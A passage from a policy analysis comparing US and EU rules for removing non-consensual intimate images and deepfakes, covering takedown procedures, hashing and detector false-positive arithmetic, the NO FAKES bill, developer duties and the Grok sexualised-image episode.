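| Step | TAKE IT DOWN Act | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who may file | The person shown, or someone authorised | Anyone |
| What the complainant must explain | Good-faith belief that there was no consent | Why the content is illegal |
| Time limit | 48 hours | "Timely", no fixed hours |
| Copies | Reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies | No specific duty in the notice procedure |
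| Reasons for the poster | Not required | Required |
| Appeal by the poster | Not required | To the host, an outside body or a court |
| If the host refuses | Complaint to the FTC | Same appeals as the poster, plus the national regulator |
| Repeated false complaints | No provision | Suspension of the complainant's notices, after a warning |
| Public counts of complaints | Not required | Required, except from small hosts |

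Most of the European protections apply after the removal, and the image stays down during an appeal. Congress could therefore have required platforms to give reasons and allow appeals without making the nurse wait any longer. The European procedure is weaker at the start, because a slow host can keep her waiting and then argue that it acted in time.

### The Michigan audit of X

The best evidence that a legal duty changes how a host treats these complaints comes from an experiment on X. In *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), researchers mostly at the University of Michigan generated nude images of five fictional women. They used facial recognition and reverse image searches to check that none resembled a real person. They then posted all five images from each of ten new accounts, making 50 posts.

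The researchers then wrote to X as the women in the pictures. For 25 posts, they used X's form for non-consensual nudity and said the photo showed them and they had not agreed to its publication. For the other 25, they claimed to own the copyright, using X's form under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the American law that gives hosts an incentive to remove infringing material after a notice. X removed all 25 posts reported for copyright within 25 hours, the fastest in about 13, and temporarily suspended the five accounts that had posted them. In three weeks, X removed none of the 25 posts reported as non-consensual nudity, even though its policy banned such images.

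Chance is unlikely to explain this result, even though the sample was small. X handled reports in batches and removed all the copies of one woman's picture within minutes of each other, so the 50 posts were not independent cases. But even if we count only the ten accounts, a random choice of five would match the five reported for copyright just once in 252 tries. The number of views does not explain the result either, since the posts averaged about eight views each, with little difference between the two groups.

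Li concludes in *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (Hindi, 2026), a university news article: "Legal pressure works; platform goodwill doesn't." That seems right for X in 2024. The audit does not show how other hosts applied their own policies, and all five fictional women were young and white, so it cannot show whether X treats other victims differently. It also predates the TAKE IT DOWN Act's duties for hosts. A copyright owner can sue a host that ignores a valid notice for up to $150,000 per work, but the nurse cannot sue the host under the TAKE IT DOWN Act and has to hope that the FTC takes up her complaint.

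The audit also shows that a host is easy to deceive, so the copyright channel that worked for victims would have worked equally well for an impostor. The researchers had invented the women who claimed copyright, along with their jobs and addresses. X did check that the form was complete, since in a pretest it had asked for more information when the copyright message was too short, but it did not discover that the claimants were fictional.

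### How common false notices are

Copyright takedowns provide the longest record of false notices. In *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield sampled 1,826 requests from a set of 108 million, nearly all of them automated and sent to Google's web search. In 4.2 percent, the material was clearly not the work the sender claimed to own. Another 28.4 percent raised other doubts about their validity, such as a possible fair-use defence. Most of these were probably software errors, which are less of a concern for intimate images because victims usually write their own requests.

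YouTube's public copyright form is a closer comparison, since anyone can fill it in. In the first half of 2021, YouTube classed more than 8 percent of the videos reported through the form as targets of abusive requests, a far higher rate than for the tools it restricts to vetted copyright owners. People abuse copyright claims for money and to silence critics. False reports of nude images have fewer uses, because a moderator can see at once that a video of a campaign speech contains no nudity. But Reddit received 137,536 reports of non-consensual intimate media in the first half of 2025, according to *Mapping the Burden* (Harlan, Jo and Crockett, 2026), a study of reporting systems on seven platforms. At YouTube's rate, about 11,000 of those reports would have been abusive.

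Reddit acted on 49.7 percent of those reports. The rest were not necessarily false. Some may have concerned posts that were already gone or come from strangers who could not know whether the person shown had consented. Reddit may also have made mistakes.

Copyright law has two defences against false notices that the TAKE IT DOWN Act lacks. Anyone who knowingly misrepresents that material is infringing can be liable for damages, and the poster can send a counter-notice. The host then restores the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the complainant sues. Few people send counter-notices. They must give their name and address and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court, which is a heavy burden for someone who only wants a home video restored.

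### What European appeals reveal

Many more users appeal when the process is easier. According to the European Commission, users have contested about 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own systems since 2024, and the platforms reversed nearly 30 percent of them. In the first half of 2025, the outside dispute bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52 percent of the cases they closed.

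These figures show that appeals correct many mistakes, but they do not measure how often removals in general are wrong, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case, and some outside decisions favour the user by default when the platform did not supply the content. Most of the contested decisions also applied a platform's own rules on matters such as spam or nudity, and few involved a claim that the content was illegal.

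For sexual content, the reversal rate can be even higher. Harlan and colleagues report that users appealed 894,000 of Meta's actions against adult nudity and sexual activity in the last quarter of 2025, and that Meta later restored 750,000 of the items, or 84 percent. Again, most of these cases probably did not involve a complaint from the person shown, but they show that Meta, despite its long experience with nudity rules, still removes a great deal that it later decides to allow. The TAKE IT DOWN Act does not require platforms to reconsider a removal when the user appeals.

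### Speed and the fear of abuse

Critics fear that people will use the American procedure against lawful speech. They often cite President Trump, who told Congress in March 2025 that he would use the bill for himself because nobody was treated worse online. The Act covers only intimate images, so a host can safely reject a complaint about an unflattering political video, as long as someone reviews the video. The greater danger is to lawful sexual material, such as a performer's own work, sex education or a picture in a news story.

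Victims' advocates share some of this concern. Harlan and colleagues report that the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which runs the American helpline for victims of intimate-image abuse, warned that the Act has no safeguards against false complaints and is "highly susceptible to abuse". It also objected that people who lose lawful content may have no recourse. The organisation wants these images removed, so it has little reason to exaggerate the problem.

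Harlan and colleagues nevertheless recommend that platforms remove first and verify later. Crockett advises both the helpline and StopNCII, a service that helps platforms block known intimate images, though the paper gives her personal views. The case for speed is that a reported post can stay public while the report is pending. TikTok and X said they would hide the post from the person who reported it but leave it visible to everyone else. None of the seven platforms gave a clear timeline for its decision. The paper also cites a 2022 study by Refuge, a British domestic abuse charity, in which over half of the people who had reported intimate-image abuse received no response from the platform.

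The other concern is what the procedure demands of victims. Li, Kennon and colleagues (2025), in *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury*, interviewed 13 victims, who found the platforms' reporting systems hostile and opaque. One had so often blocked the man who was posting her images that Reddit would no longer let her report him. The interviews cannot show how common such failures are, but they explain why many victims would dread a procedure that lets the poster respond to the complaint.

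A counter-notice procedure modeled on copyright law would be especially hard on them. In the Michigan audit, X emailed the full copyright report, including the claimant's name and address, to the account that had posted the picture. If the nurse's abuser sent a counter-notice, the host would restore the image unless she found a lawyer and sued him within about two weeks, possibly without knowing who he was. Critics are right that the poster needs a way to object, but an objection should not require her to go to court.

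### Enforcement since May 2026

At first the FTC moved quickly, sending warning letters the day after the host duties took effect. The letters went to 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude (FTC, 2026). In its template for the letters, the FTC alleges potential violations, including the lack of any way to request removal, and gives the company 48 hours to get in touch. It also states that the letter is not a formal finding (FTC, 2026).

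The FTC's complaint website also accepts reports about platforms that have no request process. The FTC explains in a video guide that a victim can list up to five images on one platform per report and does not have to list duplicates. In its business guide, the agency also tells hosts to give each request a tracking number and to let people know whether the host removed the content and, if not, why. The Act does not require tracking numbers or explanations, so it is unclear whether the FTC could fine a host for leaving them out.

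By early December 2026 the FTC appeared not to have sued or fined any host under the removal section. The best-known cases under the Act have been criminal. In June the Justice Department seized websites that had published fake nudes of famous women (TechSpot, *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women*, 2026). In September a court sentenced James Strahler to 15 years in prison for crimes involving real and AI-generated sexual images and threats of violence against numerous victims (Cole, *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*, 2026). The Act's own maximum for publishing an intimate image is two years for an adult victim and three for a minor, so his sentence must reflect several counts or other offences. Neither case shows whether an ordinary social network answers removal requests within 48 hours.

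Criminal cases and warning letters have not closed the market for such images. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) cites research finding that a new American regulation did not suppress activity on three deepfake forums.

The mainstream hosts' performance is also hard to judge, because the Act does not require them to publish the number of requests, their response times or their refusals. Of the seven platforms that Harlan and colleagues examined, only X and Reddit reported intimate-image complaints separately. X counted 76,392 in the second half of 2024. Both platforms' figures predate the Act's host duties. The other five placed such images in broad categories such as "Sexual Content", which also include consensual material. The EU now gives hosts a common reporting template with separate entries for intimate images shared without consent and for deepfakes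 of other people. An American regulator could easily adopt something similar.

### Safeguards and what they cost victims

Drafters can reduce abuse of the procedure without making victims wait by requiring the host to hide an image as soon as it receives a complete request and to review the case afterwards. Suppose 95 of every 100 complete requests are valid and a review takes one day. If the images stay up during the review, 95 victims suffer another day of exposure so that five lawful posters can avoid a day's removal. Leaving the images up is worthwhile only if a day of wrongful removal does more than 19 times as much harm as a day of exposure. Even if only half the requests were valid, hiding first would probably still be right for intimate images, because viewers can save copies that later removal won't delete. For a disputed recording of a candidate just before an election, it could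 easily be better to leave the recording up during the review.

The estimates below are rough. They assume that the image is already hidden, except where the safeguard has to come before that.

| Safeguard | Time it costs the victim |
|---|---|
| Declaration, with a penalty for knowingly false statements | A few minutes before filing |
| Confirmation of an email address or phone number | A few minutes before the image is hidden |
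| Identity document | Hours or days before the image is hidden, if she has no suitable document |
| Reasons sent to the poster, without the victim's name | None |
| Appeal by the poster, with the image hidden until the decision | None, unless the host needs more evidence from her |
| Automatic restoration unless she sues | About two weeks to find a lawyer and file |
| Review by an outside body | Little or none, if she can rely on her original statement |
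| Suspension for repeated, plainly false requests | None for an honest complainant |
| Published counts of requests, refusals and reversals | None |

An identity check is the most tempting of these safeguards and the easiest to get wrong. It would have stopped the complaints from the fictional women in the Michigan audit, but it would also require someone whose intimate pictures are already circulating to send a passport to the company showing them. A host could require the check only when the poster objects and offers some evidence, such as the verified account of the performer in the video, so that most victims would never face it.

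The penalty for lying also needs careful wording. A warning like the one on Facebook's German form may discourage people with genuine complaints. The law should punish only people who knew their statement was false, and the form should say so. A rule on repeated complaints could also wrongly affect a victim who files hundreds of requests because her images keep returning. The host should count only requests that it has reviewed and found to be plainly false.

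An appeal for the poster works only if the host has a reason to take it seriously. A host that can be fined only for keeping images will rarely pay for a careful review. The law could protect a host that restores an image in good faith after hearing from both sides, or one that refuses a request and records its reasons. Some victims would then lose a case they should have won and have to wait for an appeal. The law could limit that wait to another 48 hours and require someone who did not make the original decision to review the request.

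## Requiring detection: what automated tools can establish

A victim whose images keep reappearing has to keep filing complaints unless the law makes the host look for the images. A detection duty can require the host either to find further copies of an item that somebody has already identified or to recognise a new item as synthetic before anyone has reported it. Software is good at finding copies but much less reliable at recognising new fakes.

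### Finding copies of a known item

Hosts find copies of a removed image by comparing fingerprints. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short string of digits that a program computes from a file. The host stores the removed image's fingerprint, computes one for each new upload, and blocks or reviews any upload that matches.

An exact hash, such as SHA-256, always gives the same string for the same file, but a completely different one if a single pixel changes. Two different files practically never share a hash, so false matches are not a concern. But anyone can defeat an exact hash by resizing the picture or taking a screenshot. Social networks often compress uploads, so a picture saved from one network and posted on another may fail to match even if nobody meant to disguise it.

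A perceptual hash describes what an image looks like. PDQ, which Facebook released in 2019, shrinks the image to a small greyscale square, breaks the square into patterns of light and dark, from coarse to fine, and keeps 256 of the coarsest. It records a 1 for each pattern stronger than the median and a 0 for each weaker one. Compression and resizing mostly affect fine detail, so they change few of the 256 digits.

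To compare two pictures, the host counts the digits that differ between their fingerprints. A common rule treats 31 or fewer differences as a match. If the digits of unrelated pictures were coin tosses, their fingerprints would differ in about 128 places, with a standard deviation of 8, and would almost never differ in as few as 31. Real pictures are less random, so two memes built on the same template, or two screenshots of text, can share most of their coarse pattern and match even though their words differ.

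A heavy crop or a wide border can change enough of an image's fingerprint to prevent a match. Mirroring can too, though the host can also compute fingerprints for mirrored and rotated versions. A looser matching threshold catches more altered copies but also more innocent pictures. Video systems usually fingerprint a sample of frames, so they can find a clip inside a longer video, including a news report about the clip.

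Even a tiny error rate matters when the list of fingerprints is long. If a host checks 10 million uploads a day against one million fingerprints, it makes 10 trillion comparisons a day. An error rate of one in a trillion would produce ten false matches a day, and a rate of one in a billion would produce 10,000.

StopNCII, the service for victims of intimate-image abuse, runs a shared list of this kind. The victim selects the image on her own phone or computer, which computes the fingerprint, so the image never leaves the device. StopNCII passes the fingerprint to participating companies, including Meta, TikTok and Reddit, which look for matches on their services. She can submit the fingerprint before anyone has posted the image, which no notice-and-removal procedure allows.

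The same privacy protection means StopNCII cannot check what the picture shows. Somebody could submit the fingerprint of a campaign poster, so a host should look at the first match before blocking the rest. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (Ding and Suresh, 2025) notes that a list of adult images is also harder to compile than a list of child sexual abuse images. Lists of child abuse images can draw on police databases, because any sexually explicit image of a child is illegal. An image of an adult does not reveal whether the person consented, so a list of adult images depends on victims' statements.

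Matching also cannot detect a new image. Ding and Suresh count nearly 200 "nudify" programs, which produce a fake within minutes. An abuser whose first image is on a list can make another from the same photograph with a different fingerprint.

### Recognising a new fake

Hosts use classifiers to recognise synthetic media that nobody has reported. A developer builds a classifier by training a neural network on many items labelled as real or synthetic. Training adjusts millions of numbers inside the network until its outputs mostly match the labels. The trained network then gives each new item a score, for example between 0 and 1, and the host sets a threshold above which it treats items as synthetic. Lowering the threshold catches more fakes but also raises the false positive rate, the share of permitted items that the detector wrongly flags.

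The network learns whatever distinguishes real from synthetic media in its training data. This may be a seam where a swapped face meets the neck, lips that move slightly out of time with the sound, or a faint regularity that one image generator leaves in its pictures. A new generator may leave no such trace, and compressing the file or filming it off a screen with a phone can erase one. A genuine photograph sharpened with an AI tool may also carry the same traces as a fake, which again raises the question of how much alteration the law should tolerate.

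Most of these weaknesses stay hidden when developers test a classifier on items from the same collection they trained it on. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra and colleagues (2025) instead gathered material that people had encountered online during 2024: 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen fake higher than a randomly chosen real item. The AUC is 0.5 for a detector that guesses and 1 for a perfect one.

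| Medium | Fall in AUC of open-source detectors, compared with older benchmarks | Accuracy of the best commercial detector |
|---|---|---|
| Video | 50% | About 78% |
| Audio | 48% | About 89% |
| Images | 45% | About 82% |

The open-source detectors' scores fell from close to 1 on the older benchmarks to about half that on the new material, which is little better than guessing. Commercial detectors and models that the researchers retrained on part of the new material did much better, but none matched human forensic analysts.

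Ordinary people are a poor substitute for those analysts. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca and colleagues, 2025), a study by Microsoft researchers, analysed about 287,000 answers from more than 12,500 players of an online quiz. The players were right 62 percent of the time. Trained moderators may do better, but lawmakers who rely on human review to correct a detector should not assume that reviewers can tell real images from AI-generated ones.

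Earlier detectors also scored lower on real-world material than in the laboratory. In the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a competition that Facebook and others ran in 2019 and 2020, the best entry scored about 83 percent on the public test set, while the winner scored about 65 percent on a hidden set of unfamiliar videos. Those detectors are now obsolete, and the 2025 scores are becoming outdated too, because the test material predates the generators people use in late 2026. Detectors have also changed since then, so today's scores could be higher or lower. A drafter should ask a vendor for results on recent material that the vendor did not choose, including the false positive rate on ordinary uploads, which an accuracy figure does not give.

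### The arithmetic of rare targets

The false positive rate matters so much because prohibited items are rare. Suppose users upload 10 million items a day and 0.1 percent of them, or 10,000, are prohibited. A detector that catches 95 percent of these flags 9,500 correctly. If its false positive rate is 1 percent, it also flags 1 percent of the 9,990,000 permitted items, which is 99,900. Its precision, the share of flagged items that really are prohibited, is then

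9,500 / (9,500 + 99,900) ≈ 8.7 percent

So about eleven of every twelve flagged items are lawful. More generally, if r is the share of uploads that are prohibited, s the share of those that the detector catches, and f the false positive rate, then

precision = r × s / (r × s + (1 − r) × f)

When r is small, the result depends mostly on how f compares with r. Throughout the table, the detector catches 95 percent of the 10,000 prohibited items.

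| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 499,500 | 1.9% |
| 1% | 99,900 | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 9,990 | 48.7% |
| 0.01% | 999 | 90.5% |

Precision of about 90 percent requires a false positive rate of one in 10,000. If the target is ten times rarer, the same rate gives only 49 percent precision. The best commercial video detector in the 2025 benchmark performed far worse. If its 22 percent error rate applied equally to real and fake videos, it would wrongly flag about 2.2 million items a day while finding 7,800 fakes, a precision of roughly 0.35 percent. The host could raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but it would then miss many more fakes.

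Accuracy can be a very misleading figure here. A program that called every upload permitted would be 99.9 percent accurate and would find nothing.

Moderators could check the flagged items before removing them. At a 1 percent false positive rate, they would have 109,400 items to check each day. At one minute per item, that would occupy about 228 people for an eight-hour shift, and many of the judgements would take longer than a minute.

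The same detector is far more useful on items that users have reported. If users report 10,000 items and half are prohibited, then at a 1 percent false positive rate the detector flags 4,750 correctly and 50 wrongly, a precision of 99 percent. The improvement comes entirely from the users' reports, which have already narrowed the search. Reported items are probably harder to classify than average, so the real precision would be lower.

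It is uncertain how rare unlawful deepfakes are. *The Deepfake Challenge* (Ball, 2024) cites figures that put deepfakes at 0.2 percent of online fraud incidents in 2022 and 2.6 percent in 2023. The growth estimates come from Sumsub, a fraud-detection company with a commercial interest in the threat. Synthetic media is much more common now, but most of the growth is surely in lawful material, which causes a different problem for detectors.

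### A perfect detector would still not identify unlawful media

Even a detector that identified synthetic media with perfect accuracy would not show which items are prohibited. Suppose a host receives 10 million uploads a day, of which one million are synthetic, and all 10,000 prohibited items are among those. The detector would correctly flag the one million synthetic items, but 990,000 of them would be permitted material such as advertisements, jokes, dubbed films and birthday cards. If the host removed everything flagged, 99 percent of its removals would be wrong. That percentage would rise as lawful uses of AI spread.

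To separate the 10,000 from the rest, the host needs facts from outside the file, such as whether the person shown agreed or whether the investment offer is real. A better detector will not supply those facts. It would also miss unlawful media made without AI, including real intimate images and old footage with a false caption.

Whether an intimate image was made with AI hardly matters, and a moderator enforcing the TAKE IT DOWN Act rarely needs to establish it. Ding and Suresh note that many programs that make fake nudes already put a watermark or the word "FAKE" on the result. They cite a survey in which labeling a pornographic deepfake as fictional did not make people think it less wrong.

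Ding and Suresh consider detection better suited to political deepfakes and cloned voices, where the harm depends on whether the audience is fooled. The harm from a scam call or a fabricated confession does depend on that. But a wrong answer also does the most damage in these cases, because a detector that labels a genuine recording synthetic gives a dishonest candidate an excuse. A detector score of 78 percent would be weak evidence of whether a recording is genuine.

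India requires large social networks to check what users declare about synthetic uploads, which is a duty of this harder kind. A wrong label is easier to correct than a wrongful removal, but it can still discredit real footage of a protest or a police beating. A host could reduce this risk by describing the evidence in the label ("the uploader says AI was used", "the file carries a provenance mark") and adding no label when its only evidence is a classifier's score.

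### What EU law allows

Article 8 of the European Union's Digital Services Act prohibits imposing a general obligation on hosts to monitor what they store or to look actively for signs of illegal activity. The act took this rule from a directive of 2000. Hosts may still search voluntarily, and they do not lose their protection from liability merely because they do so in good faith.

The ban allows monitoring in specific cases, and the EU's Court of Justice has gradually defined the limits. In 2012 it ruled that a Belgian court could not make the social network Netlog filter everything its users posted, indefinitely and at its own expense, to protect a music catalogue. In 2019, after an Austrian court had found a Facebook post insulting the Austrian politician Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek unlawful, the Court of Justice ruled that national courts may order a host to remove identical posts too.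 An order may also cover posts whose message is essentially unchanged, if the host can rely on automated search tools and does not have to assess the posts independently.

The most useful judgment for a drafter is the Court's 2022 ruling on Poland's challenge to a copyright directive that in practice requires large platforms to filter uploads. The Court upheld the directive, but only because of its safeguards. It held that a filter that might not adequately distinguish unlawful from lawful content would violate freedom of expression, and that platforms cannot be required to block material if they would need to assess for themselves whether it is unlawful.

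These rulings fit fairly closely with what the tools can do. A host can match a fingerprint without judging anything, so a court can order it to look for copies of an image the court has found unlawful. A duty to find every new unlawful deepfake would require the host to scan all uploads and judge consent or deception in each case. That looks like general monitoring, and it would very likely also fail the test in the Polish case. A national parliament could not simply legislate around that test, because the Court based it on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

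The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to reduce systemic risks, and lists marking deepfakes among the measures they may have to consider. In December 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Russmedia, whose classified-advertising site in Romania had carried a false advertisement that presented a woman as offering sexual services. The Court held that data protection law required the operator to identify advertisements containing sensitive personal data before publishing them, and to check that the advertiser was the person described or had that person's explicit consent. The operator could not avoid this duty by relying on a host's protection from liability. The judgment concerned an online marketplace, and how far its reasoning extends to ordinary social networks is unsettled. The required check is well suited to deepfakes because the operator has to establish consent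 rather than whether AI made the content.

### The keep-down duty in the NO FAKES bill

American law has no general ban of this kind, but the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), as the Judiciary Committee amended it in June, contains a limited one. The bill states that hosts have no duty to monitor for digital replicas except where it expressly creates one. The exception is a keep-down duty, under which a host must stop a removed item from reappearing.

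The procedure starts with a signed notice from the person shown or another right holder. The notice must identify the person and the material, and declare a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised and that no exception applies. The host must remove the material "as soon as is technologically and practically feasible". If the service mainly offers users' uploads to the public, it must also remove any later upload that matches the item's "digital fingerprint". A similar rule applies to some music services. Search engines and cloud storage services do not have to remove later matches. Copies already online when the host processes the notice require separate notices.

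The bill lets the host choose the fingerprinting technique, but the fingerprint must be unique to one piece of material, so that it is "effectively certain" not to match any other piece. An exact hash clearly qualifies. A perceptual hash with a strict threshold probably does too, but one with a threshold loose enough to confuse two memes does not. A classifier that searches for anything resembling a singer's voice falls well outside the definition.

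This bears directly on the main objection to the duty. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, has opposed several versions of the bill. Reason quotes its staff as warning that an earlier draft would make services adopt "inevitably overbroad replica filters". EFF's *Tell Congress* (2026) predicts that the current version would lead to filters that look beyond exact matches for "anything that might be a digital replica". The current text does not require such filters, but hosts might install them anyway, because the bill lets them filter more widely and provides that using a removal tool does not by itself prove that they knew of a violation.

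The penalties give hosts some reason to remove posts even when a complaint is probably wrong. A host that wrongly keeps a replica up can owe $25,000 per work even if it made a good-faith effort to comply with the procedures, and up to $750,000 per work if it didn't. Suppose a host that wrongly keeps a replica up has a 1 percent chance of paying $25,000, and one that wrongly removes a post loses $5. Removal is then cheaper whenever the host thinks there is more than about a 2 percent chance that the complaint is right. A host that removes the item after a valid notice and follows the rest of the procedure is not liable. The bill reduces the damages if the host reasonably believed that the item was not a digital replica, but not if it reasonably believed that a replica was parody.

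EFF also joined a coalition letter that describes the result as a "heckler's veto" over legal speech, with platforms removing content first and reviewing it later. In an earlier letter, published by CDT (2025), civil society groups acknowledged improvements to the 2025 draft but still considered it a danger to non-commercial speech. The bill has exceptions for news, documentary, commentary, satire and parody, but matching software cannot apply them, so it would also block a copy that somebody reposts to expose the fake.

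The sponsors' new counter-notice is meant to address mistaken removals. Manatt notes that it follows the copyright model, but it is more demanding, because the person who posted the item must also sign by hand in front of a notary. The host may then restore the item after at least 14 days if nobody sues, but it does not have to. The bill also doesn't require the host to delete the fingerprint of a restored item, so the software could go on blocking other people's copies. Anyone who knowingly sends a false notice owes at least $25,000, and failing to consider the exceptions in good faith counts as knowing. EFF thinks these provisions are too weak to deter a malicious complainant. Even for a sum that large, few people who lose a parody video will go to court.

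Supporters stress that the harm reaches well beyond celebrities. *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (2026), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, describes a Baltimore school employee who allegedly faked a recording of the principal making racist remarks. It also describes "Heart on My Sleeve", a song with cloned voices of Drake and The Weeknd that drew hundreds of thousands of listens before streaming services took it down. A keep-down duty would have spared the artists from reporting each new upload of the song, but it would not have stopped the first upload.

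YouTube, TikTok and OpenAI have endorsed the bill, along with record companies, film studios and unions. The support of YouTube and TikTok, both large hosts, is decent evidence that they consider the matching duty workable. It is weaker evidence that the duty would be workable for smaller services, which may have no matching system yet. Spotify and a trade group for music streaming welcomed the changes but wanted further work on the text. RIAA's *Unanimous Senate Action Advances NO FAKES Act*, a statement from the record industry's trade association, cites the White House's legislative framework for AI, which recommends that Congress protect against unauthorised replicas and prevent people from abusing such a law to stifle speech.

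The committee approved the bill unanimously by voice vote (Donaldson, 2026), but a few senators raised First Amendment concerns that they expected to resolve before a vote of the full Senate, according to Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel*. Senator Ted Cruz, who had supported the bill in committee, later blocked it over free-speech concerns, including whether it might cover the AI images that President Trump shares or satire from The Onion. Raw Story reports that Cruz offered to keep working on the bill, and that Senator Chris Coons called it the "most baked, ready-to-go" AI bill. The bill will lapse unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

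### Detection duties the tools can support

The evidence supports a duty to find copies of an item that a court or a host has already found unlawful. This duty suits intimate images best, because a new caption or context seldom makes a copy lawful. The law should require a perceptual hash with a strict threshold, since an exact hash is too easy to evade, and it should require the host to review a sample of the matches. When the host reverses a removal, it should have to delete the hash and tell anyone who received it from the host. For political material, a moderator should judge each match in its new context.

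Classifiers can help with reported items if the host treats the score as one piece of evidence and the law does not make it decisive. They may also help with paid advertisements, which are fewer than ordinary posts and which a host can hold while it asks for proof. A duty to screen advertisements for cloned celebrities therefore has a reasonable chance of working even with an imperfect detector.

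No detector is nearly accurate enough to support a duty to find and remove all unlawful deepfakes among ordinary uploads. Ball warned state legislatures in 2024 that technically impossible mandates "create the illusion of safety but not the reality of it", and recommended punishing people who provably distribute deepfakes with malicious intent. His warning mainly concerned watermarks, but it applies even more to this duty. A host facing fines for every deepfake it missed would have to set its detection threshold very low and would remove large amounts of lawful media. To allow for better tools, a legislature can let a regulator impose a wider duty once independent tests on fresh material show a false positive rate well below the share of uploads that are unlawful. Even then, the duty should cover only content that the host can establish is unlawful from the item and the complaint.

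## Placing duties on AI developers

A host can only act on a deepfake after someone has made it, but a law can intervene earlier by placing duties on the developer of the software used to make it. False-news laws offer almost no experience of this approach because they punished authors and sometimes hosts, and hardly any covered writing tools. Unlike a word processor, which adds nothing to a false report, an image generator does nearly all the work of making a deepfake once the user supplies a photograph and a sentence.

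The closest precedents come from copyright law. In 2005 the US Supreme Court held that distributors of file-sharing software, including Grokster, could be liable for their users' infringement if they had promoted it. US law also bans dealing in tools made to break the digital locks on films and music. Minnesota now cites cases on both rules to defend its ban on AI tools that undress people in images.

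### Refusing, marking and withdrawing

A law can require developers to refuse certain requests, to mark whatever their systems produce, or to withdraw a product or feature.

Developers can build in refusals at several points. They can remove sexual images from the training data, so the model learns less about making them, and then train the model to decline certain requests. One filter can check the wording of each request, and another can look for a real person's face in any uploaded photograph. A classifier can check the finished picture before the user sees it. None of these measures is reliable alone. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) cites research in which models could still produce child sexual abuse material after developers had filtered the training data.

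A developer nevertheless has better evidence than a host, because it sees the original photograph and the instruction as well as the result. If someone uploads a picture of a clothed woman and asks the tool to undress her, the only important fact the developer doesn't know is whether she agreed. It can rarely check that, so a cautious developer will refuse every such request.

A provenance mark can help hosts and viewers recognise an image later, though it does not stop anyone from making the image. A company can easily switch off a feature that runs on its own servers, either for everyone or for a single state. Withdrawing an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, is much harder because the developer can take the file down but cannot recall copies already downloaded.

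### The Grok episode

On December 29, 2025, X added a feature that let users alter real photographs with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. People used it to show the subjects undressed, in bikinis or in sexual poses, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Many of the results appeared as public replies on X. xAI also owned X, so the same business made the tool and hosted its output.

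The best-known estimate of how many sexualised images Grok produced comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit. It randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok produced over 11 days. With the help of AI, it classed 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65 percent, as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children. Scaling up to all 4.6 million images gives an estimate of about three million sexualised images, including some 23,000 of children.

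Sampling error hardly affects the larger figure. The smaller one is less certain, because 101 cases in a sample of this size are compatible with a true total of about 19,000 to 28,000. The definition of "sexualised" matters more than sampling error. The centre counted pictures of people in underwear or swimwear, and Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that the centre did not examine the original photos or the prompts, or determine consent. Some of the three million images probably showed people who had consented or who did not exist, so the total is not a count of victims.

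The New York Times separately estimated at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, or about 200,000 a day. According to a document published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), the newspaper ran 525,000 images that Grok had posted between January 1 and 7 through two AI models, one to find women and the other to judge whether the image was sexual, and then checked a selection by hand. The centre's estimate was higher, at 273,000 a day, but it also counted men and children. The two results are reasonably close for such different methods.

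These proportions also affect how accurate a filter's flags are. Unlawful deepfakes are rare among ordinary uploads, so most of a host's detections are false alarms. About two in three of Grok's outputs in those 11 days were sexualised. If a filter had caught 95 percent of those and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the rest, more than 99 percent of the images it flagged would have been sexualised. But it could not have told which of them were unlawful.

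Governments reacted within days. India's IT ministry gave X 72 hours to report what it had done, and Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Britain's Ofcom opened an investigation that could lead to a fine, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). The European Commission opened a case under the Digital Services Act later in January, and California's attorney general began an inquiry.

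X at first put the responsibility on users, warning that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would be treated like someone who uploaded it. On January 9 it said it had limited the feature to paying subscribers, but The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026) reports that other users could still edit images. On January 14 X added technical blocks on undressing real people, but the separate Grok app reportedly still produced such images, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that still found explicit AI-generated content on Grok's platform.

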